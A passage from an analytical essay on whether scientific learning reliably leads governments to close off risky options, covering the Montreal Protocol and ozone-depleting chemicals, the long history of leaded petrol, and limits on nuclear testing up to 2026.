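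A planner who relies on these forecasts cuts emissions too little until she learns the truth in 2100. The average loss is $1.1 trillion of consumption, in present value and 1995 dollars. If the hidden feedback instead reduces warming by 30%, the planner cuts emissions too much, but the average loss is only about $10 billion. In this model, false reassurance is about a hundred times as costly as false alarm. That ratio depends on the assumed feedbacks and on how DICE values damage from warming, and it can't be applied to ozone. More generally, learning that looks like progress at the time can lead a planner to make choices that cause large losses.

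Between 1979 and 1985, research on CFCs made governments less inclined to act although the danger was growing. This counts against the direction part of the ratchet claim. The evidence supports the persistence part better, since the United States kept its aerosol ban even while the case for it seemed to be weakening. By then manufacturers had replaced the CFCs in their sprays and had little to gain from switching back.

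### A treaty built to be revised

In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to freeze and then halve their use of the main CFCs. Historians disagree about whether the protocol was a direct response to the ozone hole. Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators, and Edward Parson both doubt that the hole was decisive. By then, CFC emissions had started to grow again, forecasts that allowed for this growth showed larger losses, and a big international assessment had brought scientists closer to agreement. When the delegates signed, nobody had yet established what caused the hole. Two weeks later, scientists announced that research flights over Antarctica had found high levels of chlorine monoxide where ozone was disappearing.

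The influence of new findings on the next agreements is much clearer. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone was also declining over the populated middle latitudes of the northern hemisphere, by more than models had predicted. Within two weeks DuPont said that it would stop making CFCs. Members of the Protocol then tightened it in London in 1990 and in Copenhagen in 1992. The main requirements for developed countries were:

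| Agreement | CFCs | Other chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze at 1986 levels, then a 50% cut by mid-1998 | Freeze on halons, used in fire extinguishers |
| London, 1990 | End by 2000 | End halons and carbon tetrachloride by 2000, and methyl chloroform by 2005 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End by 1996 | End halons by 1994 and the two solvents by 1996; phase out hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) by 2030; freeze methyl bromide, a pesticide |
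| Kigali, 2016 | Already ended | Cut hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) by 85% by 2036 |

Developing countries had later deadlines, including 2010 for ending CFCs. The Multilateral Fund helps them meet their obligations, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Expanding the Watch*. Members also agreed to restrict trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out risked losing suppliers and customers. Every country has now joined the treaty.

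Two features of the treaty made tightening routine. The first is that members must have experts review the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years. NOAA, the US agency that helps to produce the scientific assessment, published a timetable for the 2026 edition that began in 2024 and included several rounds of drafts and outside review before delivery on 31 December 2026. Because the date is fixed, nobody has to persuade governments to look at the evidence again. Governments would still receive a reassuring forecast like that of 1984, but they would also receive its correction a few years later.

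The second feature is the adjustment procedure. Treaties normally bind a country only to what it has ratified, so each tightening could take years and still not bind every member. Under the Protocol, members can change the size and timing of cuts in any chemical the treaty already covers. If they try and fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes majorities of both the developed and the developing countries voting. The change binds every member, including those that voted against it, six months after formal notice. In 2007 members used this procedure to bring forward the phase-out of HCFCs by about ten years.

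Adding a new chemical to the treaty requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In London and Copenhagen, members both adjusted the timetable for CFCs and amended the treaty to add other substances. The Kigali deal on HFCs was also an amendment.

The adjustment procedure allows members to loosen rules as well as tighten them. In 2018 they used it to let developed countries keep using small amounts of HCFCs in a few more applications, such as servicing existing fire-protection equipment. The required cuts have mostly become stricter because most of the evidence since 1985 has shown that the chemicals are harmful or that they can be replaced.

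### Substitutes and the companies that made them

In the threshold model, a good substitute reduces what society loses by banning a product, so even a modest probability of harm can justify a ban. This helps explain why aerosols were regulated first, and why the later deadlines moved up so quickly once industry found alternatives for refrigeration and foam.

The industry's structure also helped. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter, so governments could regulate relatively few factories instead of every refrigerator owner. The big producers also had the laboratories to develop replacements and could expect to sell them at higher prices. They had contested the science for years, as lead producers had done over leaded petrol. But in 1986 DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created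 a market for them, and American producers came to support international limits. They already faced restrictions at home and wanted foreign competitors to face them too.

The prospect of regulation gave companies a reason to look for substitutes, and when that prospect faded in the early 1980s, DuPont largely stopped looking. The falling forecasts of ozone loss may therefore have delayed the substitutes as well as the rules.

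The first replacements for CFCs also carried risks. HCFCs still destroy ozone, though much less than CFCs do. HFCs contain no chlorine and do not deplete ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, as the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) explains. By closing off CFCs, governments encouraged industry to use more HCFCs and HFCs, which they later had to restrict too. Risky options have closed steadily for a fixed list of chemicals from 1974, but when the replacements are included, some options opened for a few decades before they closed.

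Under the Kigali Amendment, countries are to reduce HFC consumption by 80% by 2047, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). This could avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. Governments extended an ozone treaty to limit warming, partly because its fund, reporting rules and experts were already in place.

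### Illegal production of CFC-11

The hardest test of whether the restrictions would last came in 2018, when Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues found that the decline of CFC-11 in the atmosphere had slowed by about half after 2012. The decline should have been steady, since countries had reported almost no production of the gas, once used to make insulating foam, since 2006, and the worldwide deadline for ending production had passed in 2010. The team estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, based on roughly how fast the atmosphere destroys the gas. Old foam and refrigerators still leak CFC-11, but it was hard to see why they would suddenly leak so much more.

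The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, which suggested that the emissions came from the north. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, air rich in CFC-11 also carried other industrial gases from eastern Asia. Later in 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies had told its investigators they were using CFC-11 in foam, mostly because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

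In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues narrowed the search by combining measurements from a South Korean island and a Japanese island with wind models to trace the polluted air to its source. Emissions from eastern China had grown by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly in the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This growth accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. The rest may have come from places too far from any suitable station to be detected.

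The Chinese authorities inspected foam factories, shut down illegal producers and tightened controls on the raw materials. By 2019 global emissions were about 18,000 tonnes a year below their recent high, and back to around their level before the increase.

No government had permitted the new production, so under the definition used for the ratchet claim, the option never reopened. That definition is rather generous, because the gas harms the ozone layer whether or not a factory has permission to make it, and for several years people were making it after the treaty had supposedly ended its production. The rule held because scientists kept measuring the gas after production had officially stopped, and because a government with the power to close the factories chose to do so.

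The same weakness remains for other gases. At their meeting in November 2026, members discussed a continuing gap between the amount of HFC-23 countries report and the amount scientists observe. HFC-23 is a very strong greenhouse gas. Members asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share data voluntarily, according to the Ozone Secretariat, but could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations in poorly covered regions. They also gave the Multilateral Fund $695 million for 2027–2029, including $335 million carried over from earlier funding, down from a record $965 million for the previous three years.

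### Recovery and what remains permitted

According to the Secretariat, the world has phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the 2022 international assessment projected the ozone layer would return to its 1980 condition by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if current policies continued. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year.

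Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that space debris and emissions from feedstocks could delay the Antarctic ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade, into the 2070s. Feedstocks are ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use to make other products. The Protocol generally does not limit them, on the assumption that almost none escapes, but the 2022 assessment found larger emissions than expected. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) records that members nevertheless postponed a decision on feedstocks. Aircraft still carry halon 1301 to put out fires because there is no effective alternative.

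The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor measure of how well the treaty is working. WMO (2026) reported that the 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring because of an unusually strong polar vortex, and it covered 10.5 million square miles at its greatest extent. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that it would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their peak level of 2000, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026).

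The Protocol still does not control nitrous oxide, although Crutzen showed in 1970, before anyone suspected CFCs, that nitrogen oxides destroy ozone, and nitrous oxide is their main source in the stratosphere. In July 2026 Lesotho proposed asking the treaty's experts for more information about the gas. It withdrew the proposal at once, but delegates still argued heatedly about it, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Some thought that nitrous oxide fell outside the treaty's scope and would distract from existing work. Much of the nitrous oxide that people emit comes from fertilised soil on farms all over the world, and no small group of producers could sell farmers a replacement.

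## Leaded petrol: a danger known early and closed off late

Before leaded petrol went on sale, scientists warned that it could poison the public, but its use in the United States grew for about fifty years. The last country to allow it in cars banned it in 2021.

Lead was added to petrol to prevent knock, which happens when some of the fuel in a cylinder explodes by itself instead of burning smoothly. In December 1921, engineers at General Motors found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in each gallon stopped knock and allowed more powerful engines. Treating a gallon cost only a penny.

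### Warnings before the first sale

Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health" and predicted that lead dust would hang over busy streets. As Rosner and Markowitz (1985) recount in *A 'Gift of God'?*, an assistant surgeon general wanted the Service to run experiments, but the director of its laboratory division objected that these might take a year and that ordinary use would show whether there was a risk. He advised relying on the industry for data. When the Surgeon General asked for it, Thomas Midgley of General Motors replied that the industry had considered the question seriously but had no experimental data.

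Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923. The Service had chosen to learn about its effects from actual use, but had not arranged for anyone to measure them. General Motors did pay the US Bureau of Mines to expose animals to exhaust fumes. By August 1924 the contract required the Bureau to get the Ethyl Corporation's approval before publishing. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey had formed that company to sell the additive.

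Of the 49 workers who worked on tetraethyl lead at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey, five died and 35 fell seriously ill in late October 1924. Many hallucinated, and some became so violent that they had to be put in straitjackets. Reporters soon learned of earlier deaths at two other plants. New York City, Philadelphia and several other cities and states banned the sale of leaded petrol.

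The Bureau of Mines published its preliminary findings the day after the fifth death and judged the danger of lead building up in the streets to be "seemingly remote". Critics pointed out that the Bureau had kept the animals' cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust accumulate (Kovarik 2005, *ETHYL*).

After Bayway nobody disputed that the concentrated additive could kill. But the deaths did not show what small amounts of lead from exhaust pipes would do to people over many years. The manufacturers could fix the factory problem with better ventilation and closed equipment, and promised to.

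### The 1925 conference and the committee's report

Ethyl suspended sales on 5 May 1925, and two weeks later the Surgeon General brought together more than 100 people from industry, labour and public health. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, had warned that poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading authority on industrial lead poisoning, said it was possible to control conditions within a factory but not across a whole country. Henderson wanted manufacturers to prove the product was harmless before they sold it. Most of the public health professionals disagreed and thought a ban would need strong evidence that leaded petrol was hurting people.

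The companies also told the conference that leaded petrol had no substitute. Kovarik shows from their own papers that they knew otherwise. Midgley had called alcohol the fuel of the future in an internal memo, and a few months after the conference a Standard Oil executive wrote that petrol blended with benzene was at least as good as Ethyl's product. By denying that there were substitutes, the companies made a ban look more costly than it would have been.

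The conference asked for a committee of seven experts, who had about seven months to report. The U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926) describes their study of 252 men, most of them from Ohio, where leaded petrol had been in use longest. Doctors compared 77 drivers who used leaded petrol with 36 who used ordinary petrol, and 57 garage and filling-station workers who handled leaded petrol with 21 who did not. They also examined 61 men from factories with a serious lead hazard, to check that their tests worked. The examiners did not know which group each man belonged to.

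The two groups of drivers had nearly the same amount of lead in their faeces, and 12% of each had red blood cells with the dark spots that lead can cause. Workers who handled leaded petrol had slightly more of both, but no detectable symptoms. Over 90% of the factory workers had spotted cells. The committee concluded that there were "at present no good grounds" for a ban, provided that proper regulations controlled distribution and use.

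The study was careful, but its subjects were the wrong people, all adult men, and their typical exposure of about two years was too short. The committee acknowledged these limits. It warned that wider use might create a greater hazard and that longer experience might reveal chronic disease, and it urged Congress to pay for further research.

A study that finds no harm is reassuring only if it would probably have detected harm. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 50% chance that leaded petrol harms the public. If a test that detects 80% of real harms and wrongly flags 10% of safe products finds nothing, that chance should fall to 18%. If the test detects only 15% of real harms, it should fall only to 49%. The committee's study was probably closer to the second test in its ability to detect slow damage to children, so its result should hardly have changed anyone's mind about that danger. The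 newspapers nevertheless reported that leaded petrol was safe.

Sales resumed in June 1926, and New York City lifted its ban after a little over three years. Governments had closed an option after alarming news and reopened it after reassuring news, so this first closure did not persist, as the ratchet claim says it should. People later forgot the bans. When Chicago banned leaded petrol in 1984, the *New York Times* called the ordinance the first of its kind, although the paper had reported on the earlier bans.

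### Kehoe's standard of proof

The Public Health Service left further research to the industry, as the physician Robert Kehoe had advised. Kehoe was Ethyl's medical director and ran a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. According to Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, the lead industry had built the laboratory and paid all of his salary except for one dollar a year from the university.

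At the 1925 conference Kehoe had promised that distribution would stop "from that moment" if anyone showed an actual hazard to the public. Until then, he said, nobody should discard such a useful material on the basis of opinion. This position favoured the seller, because leaded petrol would stay on sale for as long as the question was open, and the public would bear any harm while scientists looked for proof. It still sounded reasonable, especially as the critics had few data on the general public.

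The industry also paid for most of the research that could have supplied the proof. Kehoe told the US Senate in 1966 that the makers and distributors of lead additives had sponsored most of the research on lead in the general population. These companies had little reason to fund studies of children or of low doses over many years, where harm was most likely to appear. Kovarik reports that lead industry officials offered Randolph Byers research money after he found behaviour problems in 20 lead-poisoned children in 1943. When he refused it, they threatened to sue, and his research did not continue.

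Kehoe's theory made it even harder to prove that leaded petrol was harmful. In 1925 he reported finding lead in the excreta of men with no known exposure to it. Other experts at the conference replied that normal people excreted no lead, so he must have overlooked an exposure or made a technical error. Kehoe came to believe that the human body naturally contained lead and could get rid of it as fast as it came in. He argued that lead did no harm below a threshold of 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood. He defined poisoning by symptoms that a doctor could recognise, so a child who was only a little slower at school did not count as evidence.

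Leaded petrol also made its own harm harder to detect. To measure its effects, researchers needed to compare people who had breathed the exhaust with people who had not, and by the 1950s few Americans were left in the second group.

In 1959 the industry asked to raise the maximum amount of additive from three to four cubic centimetres per gallon. Officials still lacked the evidence they needed after more than thirty years of use, and a Public Health Service committee regretted that nobody had carried out the studies recommended in 1926. But the committee found no sufficient reason to object, and the limit went up.

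### Patterson's measurements of natural lead

The first effective challenge came from outside medicine. Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, was measuring lead in meteorites to find the age of the Earth. His samples kept picking up lead from the air, the water and even his own hair, so he built a much cleaner laboratory. He then found that earlier researchers had mistaken modern contamination for the natural level of lead.

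In 1965 Patterson estimated from geochemical evidence that air had contained about 0.0005 micrograms of lead per cubic metre before industry. City air by then contained more than 1 microgram, roughly 2,000 times as much. He estimated that Americans' blood contained at least 100 times the natural level of lead. His estimates still look sound. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* estimates that leaded petrol, at its peak effect, raised lead in airborne particles to 100 to 2,600 times the expected natural concentration. Patterson and his colleagues also analysed old snow in Greenland and reported in 1969 that its lead content had risen more than 200-fold since 800 BC, most sharply after 1940.

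These measurements did not show that anyone was ill. Patterson argued that such exposure was probably doing harm that doctors could not detect, but he had no evidence from patients. He did refute Kehoe's belief that the lead in ordinary people was natural, which had been the main reason for presuming it harmless. The men in Kehoe's comparison group had lead in their bodies because they too had been taking it in from polluted surroundings.

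Kehoe reviewed the 1965 paper before publication. He thought it badly wrong but recommended printing it so that others could demolish it. Patterson lost research funding after he spoke out, and members of his university's board who worked in the oil industry pressed for his dismissal.

### Needleman's study of children's teeth

The evidence of harm to apparently healthy children came mainly from Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist and paediatrician. He and his colleagues collected baby teeth from 2,335 schoolchildren in two towns near Boston, because teeth store lead for years while blood mostly shows recent exposure. In 1979 they published a comparison of 58 children whose teeth contained a lot of lead with 100 whose teeth contained little. None had a diagnosis of lead poisoning. After adjusting for differences such as the parents' education and intelligence, they found that the high-lead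 group scored about 4.5 points lower on an IQ test. Teachers who did not know the lead results also rated about 2,100 of the pupils. The more lead a child's teeth contained, the more likely the teacher was to describe the child as distractible or disorganised.

The study alone could not prove that lead was the cause, because poorer families often had both more exposure to lead and other disadvantages. Claire Ernhart, a psychologist who had received money from the lead industry, argued that Needleman had not adjusted properly for these other disadvantages and had excluded too many children. In 1983 an expert panel of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) concluded that the study neither supported nor refuted a link. Needleman then reanalysed the data, and the agency's scientific advisers accepted his main finding.

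In 1991 Ernhart and another psychologist accused Needleman of scientific misconduct. Kovarik writes that a law firm representing Ethyl had suggested an investigation. A hearing board at the University of Pittsburgh cleared him in 1992. Federal investigators later cleared him too, although they found errors in how the paper had described its methods.

Other researchers settled the scientific question by repeating the work. In 2005 Bruce Lanphear and colleagues pooled seven studies that had followed 1,333 children from early childhood. They found that an increase in blood lead from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre, far below Kehoe's threshold, was associated with a loss of about 3.9 IQ points. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* notes that scientists now know of no safe level.

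### Why lead came out of petrol

Car makers had begun to remove lead before Needleman published his study, for a reason that had little to do with lead poisoning. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel. The best way to do this was with a catalytic converter, which cleans exhaust gas on a platinum surface. Lead ruins that surface, so the new cars needed unleaded petrol. General Motors, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, now had a commercial reason to get rid of the additive it had invented.

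The EPA proposed a separate rule on health grounds in February 1972. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, the agency struggled to find scientists who would support it publicly, because so few studies had appeared. It relied on signs that lead disrupted the production of blood pigment at levels above 40 micrograms per decilitre, half of Kehoe's threshold.

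The final rule required refiners to reduce the average lead content of all their petrol in steps. Ethyl sued, despite Kehoe's promise of 1925, and a panel of judges first ruled in its favour. In 1976 the full appeals court upheld the rule, because the law was meant to be precautionary and did not require proof of actual harm. After this decision, Kehoe's standard of proof could no longer be used as a legal defence for leaded petrol.

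Sales figures help to separate the overlapping effects of converters and health rules. By 1985, ten years after the first converter cars, about 60% of the petrol sold in the United States was unleaded. The rest went mainly to older vehicles without converters. The EPA then cut the lead limit for leaded petrol from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.1 in less than a year. Converters therefore started the change and gradually shrank the market for lead, and health regulation removed most of what was left long before the old cars wore out. In Britain, health evidence mattered more. A royal commission recommended lead-free petrol in April 1983 because of the danger to children, and the government agreed the same day, years before converters became standard there.

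The phase-out also produced some of the best evidence against lead. A national survey found that Americans' average blood lead fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, closely following the decline in lead used in petrol. The Reagan administration had been considering looser limits, but the EPA tightened them after reviewing such evidence. People learned how much of the lead in their blood came from petrol largely because catalytic converters had already forced refiners to sell less leaded petrol.

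According to Kovarik, average blood lead among American children under six fell from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996. The reduction of lead in petrol was only part of the cause, since manufacturers were also removing lead from paint and food cans. Hackaday's *Why Leaded Fuel Is Still A Thing* (2026) reports that the United States banned the last leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996 and that Algeria was the last country to do so, in 2021.

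### Leaded fuel for aircraft

Small aircraft with piston engines still burn leaded fuel. The most common grade has "low lead" in its name but contains 0.56 grams of additive per litre, which Hackaday notes is more than many leaded car fuels contained. Many of these engines need high-octane fuel to run safely under heavy loads. A pilot whose engine fails is in immediate danger, while people near the airport are exposed to tiny amounts of lead.

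In 2023 the EPA formally found that lead from these aircraft contributes to air pollution that endangers public health. Three years later, the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2026), encourages airports to introduce unleaded fuel but still requires them to keep leaded fuel available until safe replacements for the whole fleet are widely accessible. One San Diego airport sold over a million gallons of leaded fuel in two years while also offering an unleaded alternative, according to Walsh (2026), in *San Diego Airport Tops U.S. in Leaded Avgas Sales*.

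The FAA's July 2026 plan aims to end the use of leaded aviation fuel by the end of 2030, or 2032 in Alaska. AVweb's *Final Unleaded Avgas Transition Plan Is Here* reports that the agency is still testing three possible replacements and has set no detailed schedule for the national changeover. *FAA Plans Updated Unleaded Avgas Roadmap* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA's deputy administrator called the timetable aggressive.

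### Whether a slow ratchet is reliable

A defender of the ratchet claim can reply that it eventually held for leaded petrol. Every country has now banned leaded petrol for cars, and the limits on lead in children's blood became stricter as the research improved. This roughly fits Parson's account of environmental regulation, in which advocates of control lose the early disputes but win later.

But if the claim has no time limit, no case can count against it, because any dangerous product still on sale might be banned one day. Lead also did its damage during the delay. Nriagu cites an estimate that Americans burned more than 6 million tons of it in petrol between 1926 and 1985. Changing the rules could not restore what children had already lost by breathing it, and some of the lead is still in city soil.

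The defender might also say that the claim concerns what people do once they have learned something, and that for the first forty years they learned very little about low doses. This is partly right. After Patterson published, the United States took about 21 years to remove nearly all the lead from its petrol, which is slow but much less than fifty. But the early ignorance could have been avoided. Officials had a warning in 1922 and a list of the missing research in 1926, and they left the research to companies that stood to lose from it. A rule about what people do after they learn offers little protection if the makers of a product can stop them from learning about it.

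Catalytic converters further weaken the case that learning reliably closes off risky options. Health evidence might well have ended leaded petrol without them, as the British decision suggests. But American regulators would have had to act against car makers as well as oil companies, and without the fall in blood lead that helped persuade them. "Reliably" should mean that learning leads to a ban soon enough to prevent most of the harm, without help from an unrelated change in car design, and leaded petrol clearly fails that standard.

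## Nuclear weapons: tests restricted, arsenals kept

Unlike leaded petrol, which did its harm slowly and out of sight, nuclear weapons were obviously deadly from August 1945, when American bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Over the next forty years, scientists learned how far the harm could spread beyond the target, but this knowledge affected testing, use and possession differently. Governments stopped testing the weapons in the open air, and most of them later stopped testing underground. No country has used one in war since 1945, although those that have them still plan for their use. Most countries that acquired them have kept their arsenals, which grew during the decades when scientists were working out the effects.

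### The ignition study and Castle Bravo

Before the first test in July 1945, physicists worried that the heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and that the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe estimated that the explosion would not be hot or dense enough for this to happen. But, as Physics Today's *Manhattan Project astrophysics* explains, nobody had measured how readily these nuclei react, so the physicists could not completely rule out the disaster when they went ahead with the test.

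Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out a fuller argument in a secret report in August 1946, after five bombs had already exploded. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release in very hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. The reaction can spread only if the gain is larger than the loss. Where they lacked data, they chose whatever assumption made ignition more likely. According to their abstract, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the losses were still larger at every temperature. The margin was narrowest, at a factor of about 1.6, at temperatures far higher than any bomb then planned could produce.

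Pessimistic assumptions protect against wrong numbers but not against overlooked processes, like the one that made the ozone forecasts fail. The three physicists admitted that a more complicated way of burning might exist and asked for more research. Their conclusion was right, but eight years later the designers of a bomb did overlook a reaction.

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected an explosion equal to 6 million tonnes of TNT, or 6 megatons, and got 15. Such a bomb gets much of its energy by fusing two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium. Bravo made its own tritium from lithium, which turns into tritium when neutrons hit it. The designers thought that only the isotope lithium-6 would do this, and that lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium, would take no part. But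 fast neutrons also split lithium-7:

n + ⁷Li → ³H + ⁴He + n

This reaction produces tritium (³H) and releases a neutron, which can split more lithium or more of the bomb's uranium. Nielsen writes that the unexpected fallout seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation, and that the death toll is disputed. Many of those exposed lived on nearby islands. The fallout also reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*. All 23 crew members developed radiation sickness, and one died that September.

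The United States exploded five more bombs in the same series within eleven weeks of the Bravo accident. One of them, Castle Romeo, used natural lithium, which is mostly lithium-7, and yielded 11 megatons instead of the forecast 4. The reaction that had made Bravo so destructive let designers use a much cheaper fuel, so the first thing they learned from the accident was a new way to build hydrogen bombs.

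### Fallout and the treaty of 1963

Bravo also turned fallout into a political issue. Within five weeks India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. Much of the concern later focused on strontium-90, a product of nuclear fission that loses half its radioactivity in about 29 years. It behaves chemically like calcium, so cows grazing on contaminated grass pass it into their milk, and children's bodies build it into bones and teeth. Its radiation can cause bone cancer and leukaemia.

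In 1958 scientists and other residents of St Louis, Missouri, began asking families for their children's baby teeth. These teeth form before birth and in the first year or so of life, so the strontium-90 in each one reflects how much was in the diet at that time. The first results, which the physician Louise Reiss published in *Science* in November 1961, showed a clear rise in strontium-90 among children born in the early 1950s. By the end of the project in 1970, families had sent about 320,000 teeth. Children born in 1963 had roughly 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as children born in 1950.

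That last comparison is famous, but it cannot have contributed to the 1963 treaty, because children born that year had not yet lost their baby teeth. Politicians at the time had Reiss's early results and the government's measurements of strontium-90 in milk. Like Patterson's measurements of lead, these proved that people were exposed, but not that anyone was ill. Experts disagreed about how many cancers such small doses would cause.

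The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had already stopped testing once, in November 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. The next month it set off the largest bomb ever exploded, at about 50 megatons. The United States resumed too, and in 1962 the world's nuclear powers carried out about 178 tests, more than in any other year. Each side resumed testing because it feared falling behind, not because anyone had found that fallout was safer than previously thought.

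In August 1963 the same three countries signed a treaty that banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. They had wanted a complete ban but could not agree on how many inspections would be needed to tell a small underground test from an earthquake. Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union had improved after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which had frightened both governments.

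The influence of fallout research is hard to separate from that of these other causes. The treaty did not ban underground tests, which would have made little sense if its main purpose had been to slow the arms race, so its limits suggest that fallout mattered. But tests in the open air were also the easiest to detect from another country, and a treaty based only on what each side could verify would have had much the same limits. Knowledge of fallout gave governments a reason to act after 1954, but they also needed a calmer rivalry and a rule they could check.

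The generals could also test underground instead. The United States carried out about twice as many tests after the treaty as before it, nearly all of them underground, and continued to develop new warheads. The generals therefore lost little from the ban, much as makers of spray cans had lost little from the ban on aerosol CFCs. France and China did not sign, and went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. No country has tested in the atmosphere since.

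### The 1996 ban and the threat to resume testing

New knowledge of harm had much less to do with the end of underground testing. Underground tests occasionally leaked, but they exposed far fewer people to fallout. The Soviet Union stopped in 1990 and the United States in 1992, when the Cold War was ending and neither urgently needed new kinds of warhead. American laboratories then developed another substitute. They check old warheads with supercomputers, powerful lasers and experiments that use plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction.

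In 1996 countries agreed on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions. Kommersant's *МИД РФ счел «туманными» перспективы вступления в силу запрета ядерных испытаний* explains that the treaty is still not in force because all 44 countries with nuclear weapons or the capacity to make them must ratify it. Nine ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China, and Russia, which withdrew its own in 2023. Even so, only India, Pakistan and North Korea are known to have tested nuclear weapons since 1996, and none of them has signed the treaty.

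This restraint came under pressure at the end of October 2025, when Donald Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, noted that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests the warheads, and that later statements from officials left unclear whether Trump meant explosions or missile flights. Vladimir Putin replied that Russia would respond in kind to a full nuclear test, and had officials prepare Russia's Arctic test site in case it was needed.

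Tandon (2026), in *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*, reports that the State Department official Christopher Yeaw clarified the American position in February 2026. He accused China of a secret explosion on 22 June 2020, which instruments in Kazakhstan had recorded as a seismic event of magnitude 2.75. He thought China had muffled it by setting it off in a large underground cavity. China called the accusation a lie. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found no conclusive evidence of an explosion and no unusual activity in satellite images. Robert Floyd, who heads the test-ban organisation, said its monitors had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. But he added that they can only detect explosions equal to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb.

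Inspectors could look for better evidence on the ground, but the treaty allows such visits only once it is in force. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), considers this one reason the dispute is so hard to settle. By not ratifying the treaty, the United States and China have denied each other evidence that might show whether either is cheating.

In March 2026 Yeaw, the senior official responsible for arms control, told the Senate that the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like, according to Reuters' *State Dept* (2026). He did not rule out underground explosions, but said that nobody had discussed atmospheric ones and dismissed a return to huge tests in the open air. So even the officials who want to match alleged Chinese and Russian tests treat atmospheric testing, which governments gave up because of fallout, as a closed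 option.

In September 2026 the NNSA, the US agency responsible for the warheads, set off an underground chemical explosion in Nevada to improve detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). As of October, Kimball said, no country was openly violating the ban, and American and Chinese officials had met quietly during the year to discuss the accusations.

One of the main arguments against new American tests is about keeping a lead over other countries rather than about health. The United States has carried out more than half of the world's 2,000 or so nuclear explosions, and it has the data from them. Experts who spoke to Losey (*Experts*, 2025) expected other countries to follow if it tested again, which would give them a chance to catch up. On this argument, the leading country should accept a ban because it has already learned so much by testing. The argument would be less persuasive to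 China, which has carried out only about 45 tests.

### Whether a taboo explains why nobody has used the weapons

Nuclear-armed countries have given up atmospheric tests, but none has similarly given up the option of using its weapons. Some, such as China, have promised not to use them first, but all plan to use them in some circumstances. A 2017 treaty bans the weapons, but no country that has them has joined. If the option of using them has closed at all, it is because of a norm against their use.

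The political scientist Nina Tannenwald makes the best-known case for such a norm in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007). Deterrence, or fear of retaliation, could also explain why governments hold back, so she looked at wars in which the United States fought an enemy without nuclear weapons. In the Gulf War of 1991, for example, American officials hinted that they might respond with nuclear weapons if Iraq used chemical ones, but they had privately decided not to, even though Iraq could not have struck back in kind. Tannenwald argues that by then American leaders considered the weapons unacceptable, partly because of decades of pressure from protesters and non-nuclear governments.

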